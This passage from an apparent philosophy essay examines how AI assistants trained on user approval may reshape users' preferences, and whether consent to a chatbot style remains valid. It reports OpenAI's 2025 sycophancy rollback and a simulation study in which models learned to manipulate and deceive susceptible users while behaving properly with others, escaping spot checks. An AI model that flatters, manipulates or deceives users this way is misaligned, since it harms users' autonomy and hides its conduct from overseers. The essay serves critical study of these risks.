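Whenever the horizon is longer than two steps, the system earns the highest total reward by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. This strategy doesn't depend on any hostility toward Bob or preference for conspiracies, because changing his mind is an easy way to increase the total.

According to Carroll and colleagues, even if these numbers are right, concluding that Bob is better off because 800 is more than 100 requires two contested assumptions: that a person's good is a sum of moments, and that his different selves score on the same scale. They add that if the natural Bob understood the arithmetic, he could report −10,000 instead of −100 to protect himself. The believing Bob could then inflate his own scores, and the sum would measure only which of them exaggerated more.

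The same numbers can illustrate a relational style. Suppose Mira starts out liking a brisk assistant and gives each brisk conversation a score of 10. Her first gushing conversation embarrasses her, so she gives it −100. But it also changes her preferences, and from then on she gives gushing conversations 100 and brisk ones −100. Over ten conversations, a gushing assistant would score 800 in total and a brisk one 100. A system that maximises her total score will therefore gush from the first conversation, and from the second onward she will sincerely approve.

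Nobody's taste changes that much overnight. The early disapproval is probably unrealistic too, since people in the British trial found the warm models more engaging from the start. A real system could therefore learn to be warm even if it optimized only for approval of its next reply.

This makes the problem harder to solve by shortening the horizon. A system that considers only the next step can't carry out a slow plan to change someone, and it has no time to make up for an initial loss like the one in Bob's case. But it will still choose anything that brings an immediate reward and does damage later, such as clickbait, which gets a click now but erodes the reader's trust. Longer horizons can let the system account for this later damage, and YouTube explored them partly to avoid clickbait.

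### Lock-in

It may be safer for the AI to ignore approval it helped to produce and serve only the preferences the user had at the start, which should remove any incentive to change her. This works for the natural Bob, because a system that follows his initial preferences leaves him alone.

Now suppose that Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the company records his preferences. The same system will show him conspiracy theories indefinitely. If he loses interest and would rather avoid them, it will pull him back, because only his recorded preferences count. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Regularly updating the record doesn't necessarily help, because if the system has kept Bob a believer, each update will show that he still wants to be one.

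They also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a user, Charlie, while he endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns even though he would otherwise have come to question them.

With lock-in, Mira's assistant would treat the choice she made in ten seconds on day 1 as her permanent preference. If she began to tire of its warmth in the second month, it would try to revive her taste for it. Her original choice would be a poor one to preserve because she knew so little when she made it.

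Serving a person's initial preferences doesn't guarantee that those preferences will last. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that serves his original ambition will encourage him to write, then keep him writing even though he rates every day as a poet at −10.

### Why the eight objectives all have faults

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that a designer might choose when preferences can change. The table describes them for a single user.

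| Objective | Preferences that count | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has at each moment | Can reward making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Those she ends up with | Ignores any earlier objection to being changed |
| Initial reward | Those she starts with | Can lock them in, or make her later self miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have developed without the AI | Can't help her do better than that, and may still cause unwanted influence |
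| Constrained real-time reward | Her current ones, as long as the AI doesn't alter their natural course | Often allows the AI to do nothing at all |
| Myopic reward | Her current ones, looking one step ahead | Weakens the system and still allows influence that pays at once |
| Privileged reward | A set that someone has judged to be correct | Depends on that judgement, and may still move her away from those preferences |
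| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | Often allows the AI to do nothing at all |

The paper proposes ParetoUD, which permits a way of behaving only if each of the user's possible selves would consider it at least as good as the AI doing nothing. It then rules out any permitted option if another is better for some selves and no worse for the rest. This protects everyone Mira might become. But the natural Bob and the believing Bob agree on so little that the AI can't do anything for either of them.

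Some of these objectives allow influence that a person would object to, while others avoid it by forbidding nearly everything, including teaching and therapy, where changing the person is the purpose. The examples are tiny, with two or three possible states of mind and numbers that the researchers chose. They prove that each objective can go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often it would. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help friends whose wants change, even without a theory of how to do it.

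Another of their examples shows why better arithmetic won't be enough. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores the nudge at −100. Once energised, she scores nudges at 100, including those she would get when tired. Bob's scores are the same, so any rule based only on scores must treat the two cases alike, yet many people would let the trainer nudge Diana and would not let the AI convert Bob. A fuller description might separate the cases, but the designer would have to know what to include, and the relevant difference seems to be how each of them came to change.

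### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

The closest public record of a chatbot company running this loop is OpenAI's account of a failed update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

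OpenAI's explanation follows the loop fairly closely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI says can favour agreeable replies. The company thinks this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says the chatbot's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

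The checks before release also relied partly on user approval. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company went with the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision. User approval had also helped to train the model, so it was a poor check on the results of that training.

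OpenAI had already given a shorter account on 29 April. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's community forum, quotes its admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In the statement itself, also titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI added that a single default couldn't suit 500 million weekly users. Simo gave much the same reason for the style menu seven months later. A menu lets people switch from a default they dislike, but it doesn't change the training signal. If OpenAI trained each style on the ratings of people who had chosen it, Friendly could become more sycophantic while Candid stayed as it was.

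*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* includes a comment from Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who welcomed the explanation but thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI says the signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Both can be right, since a signal can help catch bad replies without reliably distinguishing kind replies from flattering ones.

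The episode shows most of the loop, from outputs to reactions to training and back to outputs, but it doesn't show that users changed. The sycophantic version was fully available for only a few days, and OpenAI published no measurements of what people wanted before and after.

Simulations suggest what could happen if a company trained much harder on such ratings. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive susceptible users. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. Average ratings and spot checks would probably miss this. Because the users were simulated and the researchers had set out to study the problem, the result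 is a warning about what the incentive can produce, not an estimate of how common such behavior is in products.

### What users approved of in Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations that real users had with the company's chatbot, Claude, during one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for situational disempowerment, their term for cases in which someone's beliefs become inaccurate, her value judgements stop being authentically hers, or her actions stop matching her values.

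A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so the team mostly measured the potential for these things rather than whether they happened. For instance, a chatbot might confirm a user's theory that her colleagues are persecuting her, call her partner a narcissist, or write every message she sends to someone she is dating. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300.

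The rates depended heavily on the subject. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software development. Mira's evening talks mostly belong to the riskier group. When users' view of reality was at stake, sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism, ahead of outright invention. Users usually asked for the validation and built on it.

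Sharma and colleagues also analysed a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. This was true for distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions.

The pattern changed when the transcript contained signs that harm had occurred. Approval fell well below average when users had acted on a distorted value judgement or against their own values. These conversations often included regret, as when someone sent a message the AI had written and then felt it wasn't really her speaking. But approval stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, and most of these users continued to hold them.

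Ratings register harm if people notice it in time to complain, but they don't register a change that people take for an insight and may even rate highly. Adaptive preferences usually form unnoticed, since people seldom feel their wants shifting to fit what is on offer. If a warm style slowly alters what Mira wants, the company shouldn't expect to learn of it from her ratings.

The result has limitations. People choose which conversations to rate, and they rate a whole conversation, so nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more independent reply. They may also have liked these conversations for other reasons, such as getting help with something that mattered to them. Claude's users didn't choose a warm style from a set of options, so the study provides no direct evidence about how styles compare.

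The researchers also recorded attachment, such as treating Claude as a partner or a close friend, which offers a hint about relational style. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment, signs of actual harm became more common as attachment increased. Of the four factors they examined, attachment and treating the AI as an authority had the strongest associations. This doesn't prove that attachment causes the harm, because people in trouble may be more likely both to become attached and to come to harm.

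The share of rated conversations with these problems rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. A feedback loop could explain this rise, but so could other changes. More vulnerable people may have started to leave ratings, users may have become more willing to confide, or improved models may have given users fewer ordinary failures to complain about. Sharma and colleagues couldn't distinguish between these explanations, and they analysed single conversations, so they couldn't follow anyone over time.

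The team also tested whether training would push the model towards disempowering replies, as raw approval suggests it would. Companies often train a preference model, an AI system that predicts which reply people would prefer, and use its scores as the reward. The team took one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and used it to choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing by its scores didn't make such replies much more common, but it didn't reliably reduce them either. That is still better than the thumbs-up data alone would predict, and it suggests that a company can weaken the loop by rewarding things other than approval.

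### Aims and by-products

OpenAI says the model's behaviour was unintended, and the quick reversal fits that. Nothing in its account suggests that it set out to change users. A company could do so deliberately, though, by measuring how much people would miss its assistant and rewarding the model for raising that figure.

Training can also reward a system for changing users when nobody at the company intends it. If the reward is approval over many conversations, training can favour behaviour that works by changing what people approve of, as in Bob's case. The researcher Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed a test for this, which Carroll and colleagues describe. Roughly, the test is whether the system could get a different score if it could set the user's preferences directly. If so, her preferences are a means to its reward, and training gives it an incentive to control them.

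By that test, some influence is only a side effect. A model rewarded purely for being unpredictable would get no extra reward for controlling anyone's preferences, though its odd behaviour might well change them. A model trained to get a thumbs-up for its next reply is similar if only that reply counts. It may become warmer because people like warmth now, and months of warmth may then change what they want, but that later change doesn't increase the model's reward.

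Carroll and colleagues count both cases as incentives for influence, as long as doing well on the objective reliably changes people. Some other researchers consider side effects generally more innocuous, because nothing is optimising for them. That is reasonable for a single accident, but a side effect of a popular product recurs every day for millions of people. Once their changed preferences enter the next round of training data, the system starts to learn from preferences it helped to shape.

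Whether the company intended to change Mira's preferences matters to only one of the two accounts of consent. A company that trained its assistant to make her want it more would come much closer to controlling her choice, and so to ruling out autonomous authorisation, than one whose assistant had the same effect by accident. But if consent requires her to understand what she is authorising, an accidental change is just as much of a problem, because it wasn't among the options she was shown either.

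On the fair-transaction view, much depends on what the company knew. Before April 2025, a developer could perhaps have said that it took a thumbs-up simply as a sign of a good answer. Since then, OpenAI has published an account of how such ratings can favour agreeable replies, and Anthropic has published evidence that users rate some disempowering conversations above average. A developer that now trains a warm style on its users' approval may not intend to change them, but it has reason to check whether the training does so.

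## Whether the origin of a preference can spoil consent

Suppose the company randomly assigns new users the warm style or the neutral one and finds, three months later, that most people in both groups want to keep the style they started with. Mira sincerely agreed to keep the warm style on day 90, but she could easily have agreed to keep the neutral one if she had started with it. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about whether this kind of history weakens a person's consent, though they have mostly considered people with far worse options than hers.

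### The fox and the grapes

The standard example comes from Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes*, a 1983 book reissued in 2016. In the version of the fable he quotes, a starving fox sees ripe grapes high on a trellis and would gladly eat them. He can't reach them, so he declares them too green and fit only for louts. The fox's wants have shifted to fit what he can have, which Elster calls adaptive preference formation.

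Elster was arguing against utilitarians, who judge an arrangement by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, the fox in the fable loses nothing by being kept from the grapes, since he thinks they're sour. But he thinks so only because he is sure he can't have them, so his indifference is a poor reason to keep him away. A company would make a similar mistake if it cited its users' contentment as proof that they were missing nothing.

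People can also change their wants on purpose. Someone who can't afford to travel might set out to become fond of local walks. Elster calls this character planning and doesn't think it threatens autonomy, but he has trouble explaining how it differs from what the fox does. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three explanations in Elster's work and rejects them all. One, which Elster sometimes gives, is that the fox's change is purely causal, but deliberate changes have causes too. Another, which he stresses elsewhere, is that the change is unconscious, but people also get hungry and sleepy without deciding to, and this doesn't reduce their autonomy.

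Elster also suggests that in character planning, a person's preferences about her own preferences control the process. Colburn objects with a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A wife whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she also wants to stop having such disobedient wants. If the second preference prevails, that hardly makes her autonomous, because her upbringing drilled that preference into her.

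Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, makes the idea of an adaptive preference more precise by asking what the preference is over. Suppose a teenager would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. She learns that she isn't talented enough to write great music, so she takes up philosophy. Her preference hasn't adapted, because she always preferred philosophy to law. It is adaptive only if she persuades herself that she would choose philosophy even if she could be a great composer. If she instead gave up music because she learned that it would ruin her personal life, her preference isn't adaptive, since she was responding to new information about the option.

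Enoch thinks that an adaptive change is often irrational in one respect, like believing that the number of stars is even because someone has offered you money to believe it. The money makes the belief worth having, but it isn't evidence that the belief is true. Similarly, the teenager will be happier if she stops longing to compose, but that has no bearing on how good a composer's life would be. Enoch adds that this irrationality doesn't make the preference any less her own, and that adapting may still be sensible. La Fontaine, whose verse Elster quotes, ends by asking whether the fox's response wasn't better than complaining.

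Mira's case doesn't easily fit this model. The fox stopped wanting something he couldn't have, whereas the neutral style has always been available to Mira. She has come to want more of what she was already getting. Her preference is endogenous, but it isn't adaptive on Enoch's strict definition. The company may well profit from the change in her preference, whereas nobody profited from the change in the fox's.

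Other parts of her story are more like the fable. She might once have wanted an assistant that was kind and also quick to correct her. If she couldn't find one and has since decided that she never cared about being corrected, she has dismissed what she couldn't get, as the fox did with the grapes. Similarly, if her friends were too busy to call back and she now thinks people are generally bad at listening, she may be adapting her views to the options she has.

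### Influence that has to stay hidden

Colburn's own account applies more easily to Mira, because it doesn't depend on anything being out of reach. He defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. To decide for herself, a person must endorse the value, or be disposed to endorse it if she thought about it, and her thinking must be independent. Colburn proposes that independence at least requires freedom from *covert* influence. It can't require freedom from all influence, since nobody has that.

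Colburn calls an influence covert if it can explain a person's preference only while it is hidden from her. He borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film. In the interval, a woman wants ice cream and thinks she is responding to how nice it is. Anyone who knows about the adverts would explain her craving differently. A person's own account of why she wants something is normally part of the true explanation, but here it is irrelevant, so Colburn concludes that the woman hasn't decided for herself.

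If someone tells her about the adverts, she may still want ice cream, but the explanation must change. She may have other reasons for having some, or she may disown the desire and be left with an unwelcome craving. Similarly, once the fox realises that he believes the grapes are sour only because he can't reach them, he can't go on citing their sourness.

Crisp tests whether an influence is covert by imagining the seller announcing it. He describes a cosmetics brand, Pongo Peach, whose adverts play on an unconscious desire for adventure. If the company said outright that people with a sense of adventure should use this brand, the link would sound ridiculous and stop working.

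The company could test Mira's style in the same way by writing on the menu, "You will probably like this style more once you are used to it." Mira could read that, agree, and go on liking the style, just as people can know that they like strong tea because they grew up with it and still like it. She may not have noticed that familiarity was a cause of her preference, but that cause doesn't have to stay hidden, so Colburn has no objection to it.

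Suppose the menu included the line "We wrote this style to sound as if it cares about you, so that you would miss it." Some users would stop liking the style. Others already know that the affection is simulated and enjoy it anyway, as people enjoy a novel. So the same setting may influence one user covertly and another openly, and a company can't tell which is which from the fact that both keep it. After a month with a warm model, participants in the British trial became somewhat more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious. If Mira values her assistant because she thinks it is fond of her, and thinks so only because of its tone, then her preference rests on a poorly founded belief, as the fox's does.

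Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that this argument does not show that anything is wrong with covertly formed preferences. He suspects Colburn of confusing causes with justifications, and of overlooking the difference between what first produced a preference and what sustains it. The adverts gave the cinema-goer her craving for ice cream, but she may keep it because ice cream is nice. Similarly, Mira could have come to like warmth through repetition alone and still like it now because it helps her unwind.

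The distinction is a good one, and it weakens any conclusion about Mira's consent drawn from the company's experiment, because the experiment shows how preferences like hers begin but not why she keeps hers. Bruckner, who has defended many adaptive preferences as rational, prefers to let the person judge whether she would accept the preference on reflection. He now says that she must reflect on both its content and how it formed. So Mira should ask whether she likes being spoken to this way, and also whether she minds having learned to like it from a product.

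The second question is harder than it looks, because she may not mind either if there is nothing objectionable or if three months of agreeable conversation have left her well disposed towards the product. Bruckner's test assumes that her reflection is more reliable than the preference she is reflecting on. That assumption is reasonable for a taste in tone, but less safe if the assistant has also been helping her decide what to think, and least safe if she discusses the question with the assistant.

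### Whether the preference is bad for her

Serene Khader puts much more weight on how a person's life is going. According to her definition, quoted in a review of her 2011 book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, an adaptive preference is inconsistent with basic flourishing, forms under conditions that don't favour it, and is one we believe the person might be persuaded to change if she examined it and lived in better conditions. Khader denies that such preferences have to be irrational or unconscious, or involve disparaging what one can't get.

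Khader's account sets a high bar, and Mira's fondness for a warm assistant almost certainly doesn't meet it. In the British trial, four weeks of warm conversation made no measurable difference to people's emotional or social health. A preference for pleasant companionship in the evening is consistent with flourishing, even if a company manufactured it. On Khader's account, the company's experiment matters only if something is going badly for Mira.

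Other users could meet all three conditions in Khader's definition. One example is a man who has stopped seeing anyone, lives where there is hardly anyone to see, and says he prefers it that way because his chatbot understands him. Applying the definition to him means looking at the circumstances around his preference. Changing his chatbot's style would do little for him if he still had nobody to talk to.

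Khader's definition doesn't cover wrongs that benefit the person wronged. Suppose the company decided that cooler assistants were healthier and used a false story about battery life to make Mira stop wanting warmth. Her new preference would be consistent with flourishing, but she would still have grounds for complaint. Enoch uses this kind of case against accounts of autonomy that look only at what a person prefers. His objection doesn't quite fit Khader's definition, which also includes the conditions in which the preference formed. But under that definition, those conditions matter only if the preference is bad for the person, and consent is supposed to protect people even from some interference that would benefit them.

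### When the history includes a wrong

Enoch argues that consent matters because it matters that people shape their own lives. He divides autonomy into two values: *sovereignty*, which is having the last word on a matter, and *non-alienation*, which is having the matter settled by one's own values and deep commitments. The two usually go together, but a weak-willed smoker whose friend hides his cigarettes may live more in line with his commitments while losing the last word on whether he smokes.

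Enoch's main example is a woman in a highly conservative society who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She wholeheartedly approves of doing this, and approves of her own approval. She also has the final say over what she eats, and forcing her to eat would violate her sovereignty. But her preference came from a social order that violates her rights. Enoch thinks that acting on it therefore lacks the value of living by one's own commitments, and that her approval may show only how deeply the oppression has shaped her.

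He can't object merely that something outside her caused the preference, because none of our preferences are fully self-created. To distinguish the harmful causes, he proposes that a preference has an autonomy deficit if an injustice towards the person shaped it in the appropriate way. In his version of the fable, the fox is entitled to the grapes and could easily reach them, but Aesop takes them away because he needs the story. If the fox then stops wanting grapes, his new preference isn't autonomous.

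The words "in the appropriate way" exclude some wrongs. Enoch imagines that someone kidnaps him and locks him for years in a room with a piano, and that he comes to love playing it. His love of the piano is still his own, because the injustice of the kidnapping is incidental to it. Autonomy is also a matter of degree, and the deficit in it grows with the seriousness of the injustice and the size of its role in forming the preference. Enoch leaves open that such deficits may have other sources, such as false beliefs.

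He applies this to consent using the example of the teenager who gave up music. If she lets you take her instruments, you aren't a thief, even if she has adapted her preferences to her lack of talent. But if someone lied to her about her talent, her permission may not have the full force of consent, and he thinks this holds whether or not you told the lie.

Mira clearly has sovereignty, since she can open the menu and change the style. Whether she has non-alienation depends on whether anyone wronged her. Enoch adds that this injustice can't consist in the damage to autonomy that it is meant to explain. So a critic who argues that Mira's preferences are defective because the company wronged her must identify a wrong other than the shaping of those preferences.

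If the company lied to Mira, telling her that warmth changes only the tone when it already had results showing that the warm style made more mistakes, she is in much the same position as the teenager. Even then, the lie has to have made a difference to her preference. Enoch allows that a preference may still be autonomous if something else would have produced it anyway, and Mira might have grown just as fond of the style knowing the truth. Other wrongs would be incidental to her preference, as the kidnapping was. If the company had tricked her into a free trial, and she had come to like the warm style during it, she could demand her money back, but the preference would still be her own.

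On this view, the company's experiment doesn't count against her consent, however strong the effect, unless there was also a separate wrong. That may seem too lenient towards a company that openly trains its assistant so that users will miss it. Enoch accepts that a full account needs a substantive theory of justice, so he could agree that such training is unjust, perhaps because it exploits lonely people, but someone would still have to show that it is.

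Even if a lie had shaped Mira's preference, a finding of injustice would not by itself entitle anyone to switch her to the neutral style for her own good. A deficit in autonomy removes one of the usual reasons against interfering with someone, but it isn't a reason to interfere. The other reasons against interfering remain, including sovereignty and the practical harm a mistake could do.

### Whether adaptation explains anything

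The objections so far have mostly been to hidden causes, harm or injustice, not to adaptation itself. Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, thinks this focus is right. He argues that some moral or practical consideration other than adaptation explains what is wrong with the troubling cases. He is responding to a common view among philosophers that adaptive preferences are a reason to revise theories of morality, justice or a person's good.

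Two more versions of Mira show how this would apply to AI styles. One has loved warmth since childhood, so the assistant's style did not change her preference, but the company lied to her about the assistant's accuracy. The other came to love warmth entirely through using the assistant, but nobody lied to her or hid anything from her, and her life is going well. The first Mira has a serious complaint even though she never adapted, while it is hard to see what the second could complain about. If adaptation were the problem, we would expect the second Mira, not the first, to have the serious complaint.

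*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) argues that people who adapt their preferences sometimes make a distinctive mistake. They change what their reasons mean, with no justification except that an option has become unavailable. The paper extends this point to how much weight people give their reasons. For example, someone with a long commute cares more about a car's fuel economy than its interior. If the economical car sells out, she still has the commute, so she has no reason to start caring more about the interior.

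Mira could make a mistake of this sort without noticing. On day 1 she wanted honest advice, meaning advice that would tell her when she was wrong. By day 90 she calls her assistant honest because it sounds sincere. Nothing in her life has made correction less useful to her, but what she means by "honest" has changed to fit what she gets. Dorsey could reply that the mistake would be just as bad if she had picked it up from a magazine. That seems right, but a preference that closely tracks what a person happens to have is still a good place to start looking for mistakes.

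Dorsey is probably right that Mira's consent isn't invalid just because her preference came from the product. But its origin does make her consent weaker evidence that warmth suits her best. Companies tend to treat valid consent as proof that they chose well for the user.

### What happens if the company tells her

The accounts differ most clearly if the company shares its results. Suppose it writes to Mira that most people come to prefer the style they start with, and that she would probably have kept the neutral style if she had started with it. She thinks about it for a day and keeps the warm style.

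| Account | Before she knows | After she knows and keeps the style |
|---|---|---|
| Elster | Suspect if the change took place behind her back | Closer to character planning, though she didn't plan it |
| Colburn | Not independent if the influence had to stay hidden | Independent if she now has reasons of her own |
| Bruckner | Sound if she would accept it on reflection | Sound if she also considered how it formed |
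| Khader | Troubling only if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing | Unchanged |
| Enoch | Impaired only if an injustice to her helped to shape it | Unchanged if there was no injustice |
| Dorsey | Adaptation is no fault in itself | Unchanged |

The news matters only on accounts that depend on what she can see of her own motives. If she reacts badly, wanting the warm style but wishing she didn't, Colburn would say she has acquired a craving, and the preference would also fail Bruckner's test. Khader would still ask whether the preference was harming her.

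Suppose instead the company admits in writing that when it told Mira only the tone would change, it already knew about the extra mistakes. She reads this and again keeps the style. This may satisfy Bruckner's test, since she has considered both the preference and its history. For Enoch, though, there is now an injustice to overcome. He allows that a person can make a tainted preference her own, perhaps by understanding what was wrong with its history and endorsing it "with her eyes wide open", but he thinks her motives for endorsing it must not have the same defect. If Mira forgives the company because its assistant has spent three months soothing her doubts, she may not have made the preference her own.

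Telling users like her is also a cheap way for the company to test whether the influence depended on secrecy. If most users read the news and keep their style, it probably didn't. If many leave, the company has learned that its earlier approval figures depended partly on what people didn't know.

### Friends, schools and advertising

A sceptic may find this concern excessive, because if influence spoiled consent, nobody would ever have consented to anything. Friends make each other funnier or gloomier, schools spend a decade teaching children what to admire, and advertisers start influencing people before they can read.

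Enoch and Colburn both accept the premise. Neither requires preferences to be free of outside influence, and a theory that did would be useless. The objection succeeds against anyone who thinks that showing the assistant changed Mira is enough to show that her consent is spoiled. A critic has to name a feature that distinguishes the assistant's influence from an ordinary friend's. The most likely candidates are that the influence is concealed, that it is tailored to her, that someone profits from it, and that it leaves her with fewer alternatives.

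Concealment matters on Colburn's account, but the cinema and cosmetics examples show that it isn't new. It is less familiar for there to be nobody doing the concealing, which may be the case here. A company that trains on approval may not know which of its model's habits win people over, so it couldn't disclose them. This doesn't excuse the influence, since nobody deceived the fox either. Candour therefore requires the company to research which habits have this effect, not just publish what it already knows.

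Tailoring to one person isn't wrong in itself either. Both good teachers and con artists do it. An assistant with a memory can do it for millions of people at once, and in simulations, models trained on feedback learned to single out the few users who were easiest to manipulate. The scale is new, but it may matter more that other people don't see the tailoring. Pupils can compare notes on a teacher, and anyone can criticise a billboard, but Mira's assistant learns in private what she likes to hear, so no friend is likely to point out that it flatters her. A manipulative lover can also do this in private, so the problem isn't unique to AI.

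A preference can be autonomous even when a company profits from it, as when someone likes their baker's bread. But the profit is a reason to check the company's claims, because a company that earns more when Mira stays has little incentive to find out whether she should. Customers usually discount the claims in an advert because they can see that it is an advert. A warm assistant is harder to discount because it sounds like someone with nothing to sell, and Mira may lower her guard with it as she would with a friend. Salespeople have long exploited friendliness too, but few have been available to a customer every evening for three months, as the assistant has been to Mira.

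Mira's case is most like the fox's when she has lost alternatives. Enoch points out that consent is often consent to one thing *rather than* another. The teenager who takes up philosophy has chosen it over law. She hasn't consented to losing music, and if someone had deprived her of it, her cheerful choice of philosophy wouldn't excuse him. When Mira confirms the warm style, she accepts it over the other styles on the list, but she doesn't approve the list itself. If the company left out a kind but firm style because it kept people talking for less time, Mira hasn't consented to that omission.

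Mira's alternatives include the people in her life as well as the options on the menu. People who spent three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those with a neutral one, although they hadn't been cut off from their friends. But friendships need upkeep, and people can let them lapse because of a new romance or a demanding job. If Mira lets a few lapse because the assistant is easier, by spring it may really be the best listener she has. Her preference for it would then be reasonable given her remaining alternatives, but it wouldn't be evidence that she had agreed to have so few.

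## Whether later approval makes up for a flawed first choice

Suppose Mira learns how she came to like the warm style, keeps it, and says she is glad she picked it in the first place. The company could cite her remark in response to every complaint about day 1, when she spent ten seconds on the menu and read descriptions that may have left out what she most needed to know. But her remark is about the last three months and her decision to keep the style is about the next three, so her approval could settle one matter without settling the other.

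In John Stuart Mill's example, a passer-by pulls back a man who is about to cross an unsafe bridge, and the man is furious. According to The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, his anger makes any further interference wrong, but it doesn't make the first pull wrong, as long as nobody knew at the time that he would object. Mira's case could be the reverse, in that her approval might permit the company to carry on without making what it did on day 1 any more acceptable.

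Her approval in the third month doesn't count retroactively under either autonomous authorisation or the fair-transaction view. It doesn't change how well she understood the menu when she chose, or how the company behaved when it asked her. Some philosophers, however, think consent can be given after the fact.

### Carter's case for late consent

Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, asks when someone may coercively interfere with a person for that person's own good. Such interference seems to violate a right, so she tries to justify it by the person's actual consent, which she allows to come afterwards. Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, sets out Carter's conditions. It is enough that the person consents explicitly, before or after the interference, or is disposed afterwards to consent when asked or when given a relevant piece of information. The man at the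 bridge probably meets this last condition, since he will stop objecting once he hears that the bridge is unsafe.

Carter excludes approval that the intervention produced. Otherwise, anyone could justify brainwashing a person by brainwashing her into being pleased about it. The same rule might disqualify Mira's gladness, since three months of exposure to the AI's style may have produced it.

How much approval the rule disqualifies depends on what "produced" means. If any contribution by the intervention counts, the rule also disqualifies a grown woman's gratitude for the piano lessons that taught her to love music. If the intervention has to guarantee approval, Mira's gladness still counts, because a month with an AI doesn't guarantee that anyone will like it. In the British trial, about two in five people liked their model less as the weeks went by. Mira's case falls between brainwashing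 and piano lessons, and gladness like hers needs some further test.

Carter's argument also doesn't fit the company's case well. She defends people who interfere for someone else's good, as the passer-by does. The company didn't coerce Mira, but it wasn't rescuing her from anything, and it may have had its own reasons for wanting her to like the style.

Van De Veer's main objection applies to both rescuers and companies. If a person has a right that she can give up, she has it until she gives it up. He found it "surpassingly mysterious" that later consent could remove a right she held earlier. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, adds that rights would protect people poorly if everyone had to wait to see whether consent came. He borrows the philosopher Tziporah Kasachkoff's example of theft, which doesn't become borrowing if the owner later approves.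 Gunderson thinks apparent late consent is closer to forgiveness or approval.

### Being glad and not minding

In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, Eric Chwang (2009) argues that consent can be given after the act. He thinks critics of this idea, and some of its supporters, have confused consent with gratitude. You can consent to dinner at a friend's favourite restaurant while wishing you were going to your own. You can also be glad of something you never consented to. In his example, a prankster throws your bag into a river, and neither of you knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. When you find out, you may be delighted with the outcome and still demand that he pay for the bag.

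Chwang holds that consenting to an act means not minding it, in the practical sense that you give up your claim to complain or seek compensation. People can take that attitude before or after the act. For example, a graduate student once cited a draft of one of Chwang's papers and only then asked permission. Chwang didn't particularly want the citation, but he didn't mind it and said so.

Chwang answers most objections by arguing that they apply equally to ordinary consent. Van De Veer, for instance, worried that the morality of a rescue would depend on chance, since lightning might strike the person before she could give the consent her rescuer was counting on. Chwang replies that a surgeon can be unlucky too, if someone tricks her into believing that a patient has agreed. Both the rescuer and the surgeon acted without consent if we judge them by what actually happened, but neither is at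 fault if we judge them by what they could reasonably expect.

This makes late consent coherent, but it doesn't show that Mira gave it when she said she was glad. Perhaps she was glad because the assistant got her through a bad month, as the prank happened to save you from the scorpion. She could be grateful for that and still object that the company told her only the tone would change. To learn whether she minds, the company would have to tell her what it did, because she can't waive a complaint she doesn't know she has. If it tells her and she says it doesn't matter, then on Chwang's account she has let the company off, though that doesn't mean she understood the menu on day 1. Whether we call this consent or forgiveness matters less than Chwang and Gunderson suppose, at least for a company that wants to know whether its customer has a grievance.

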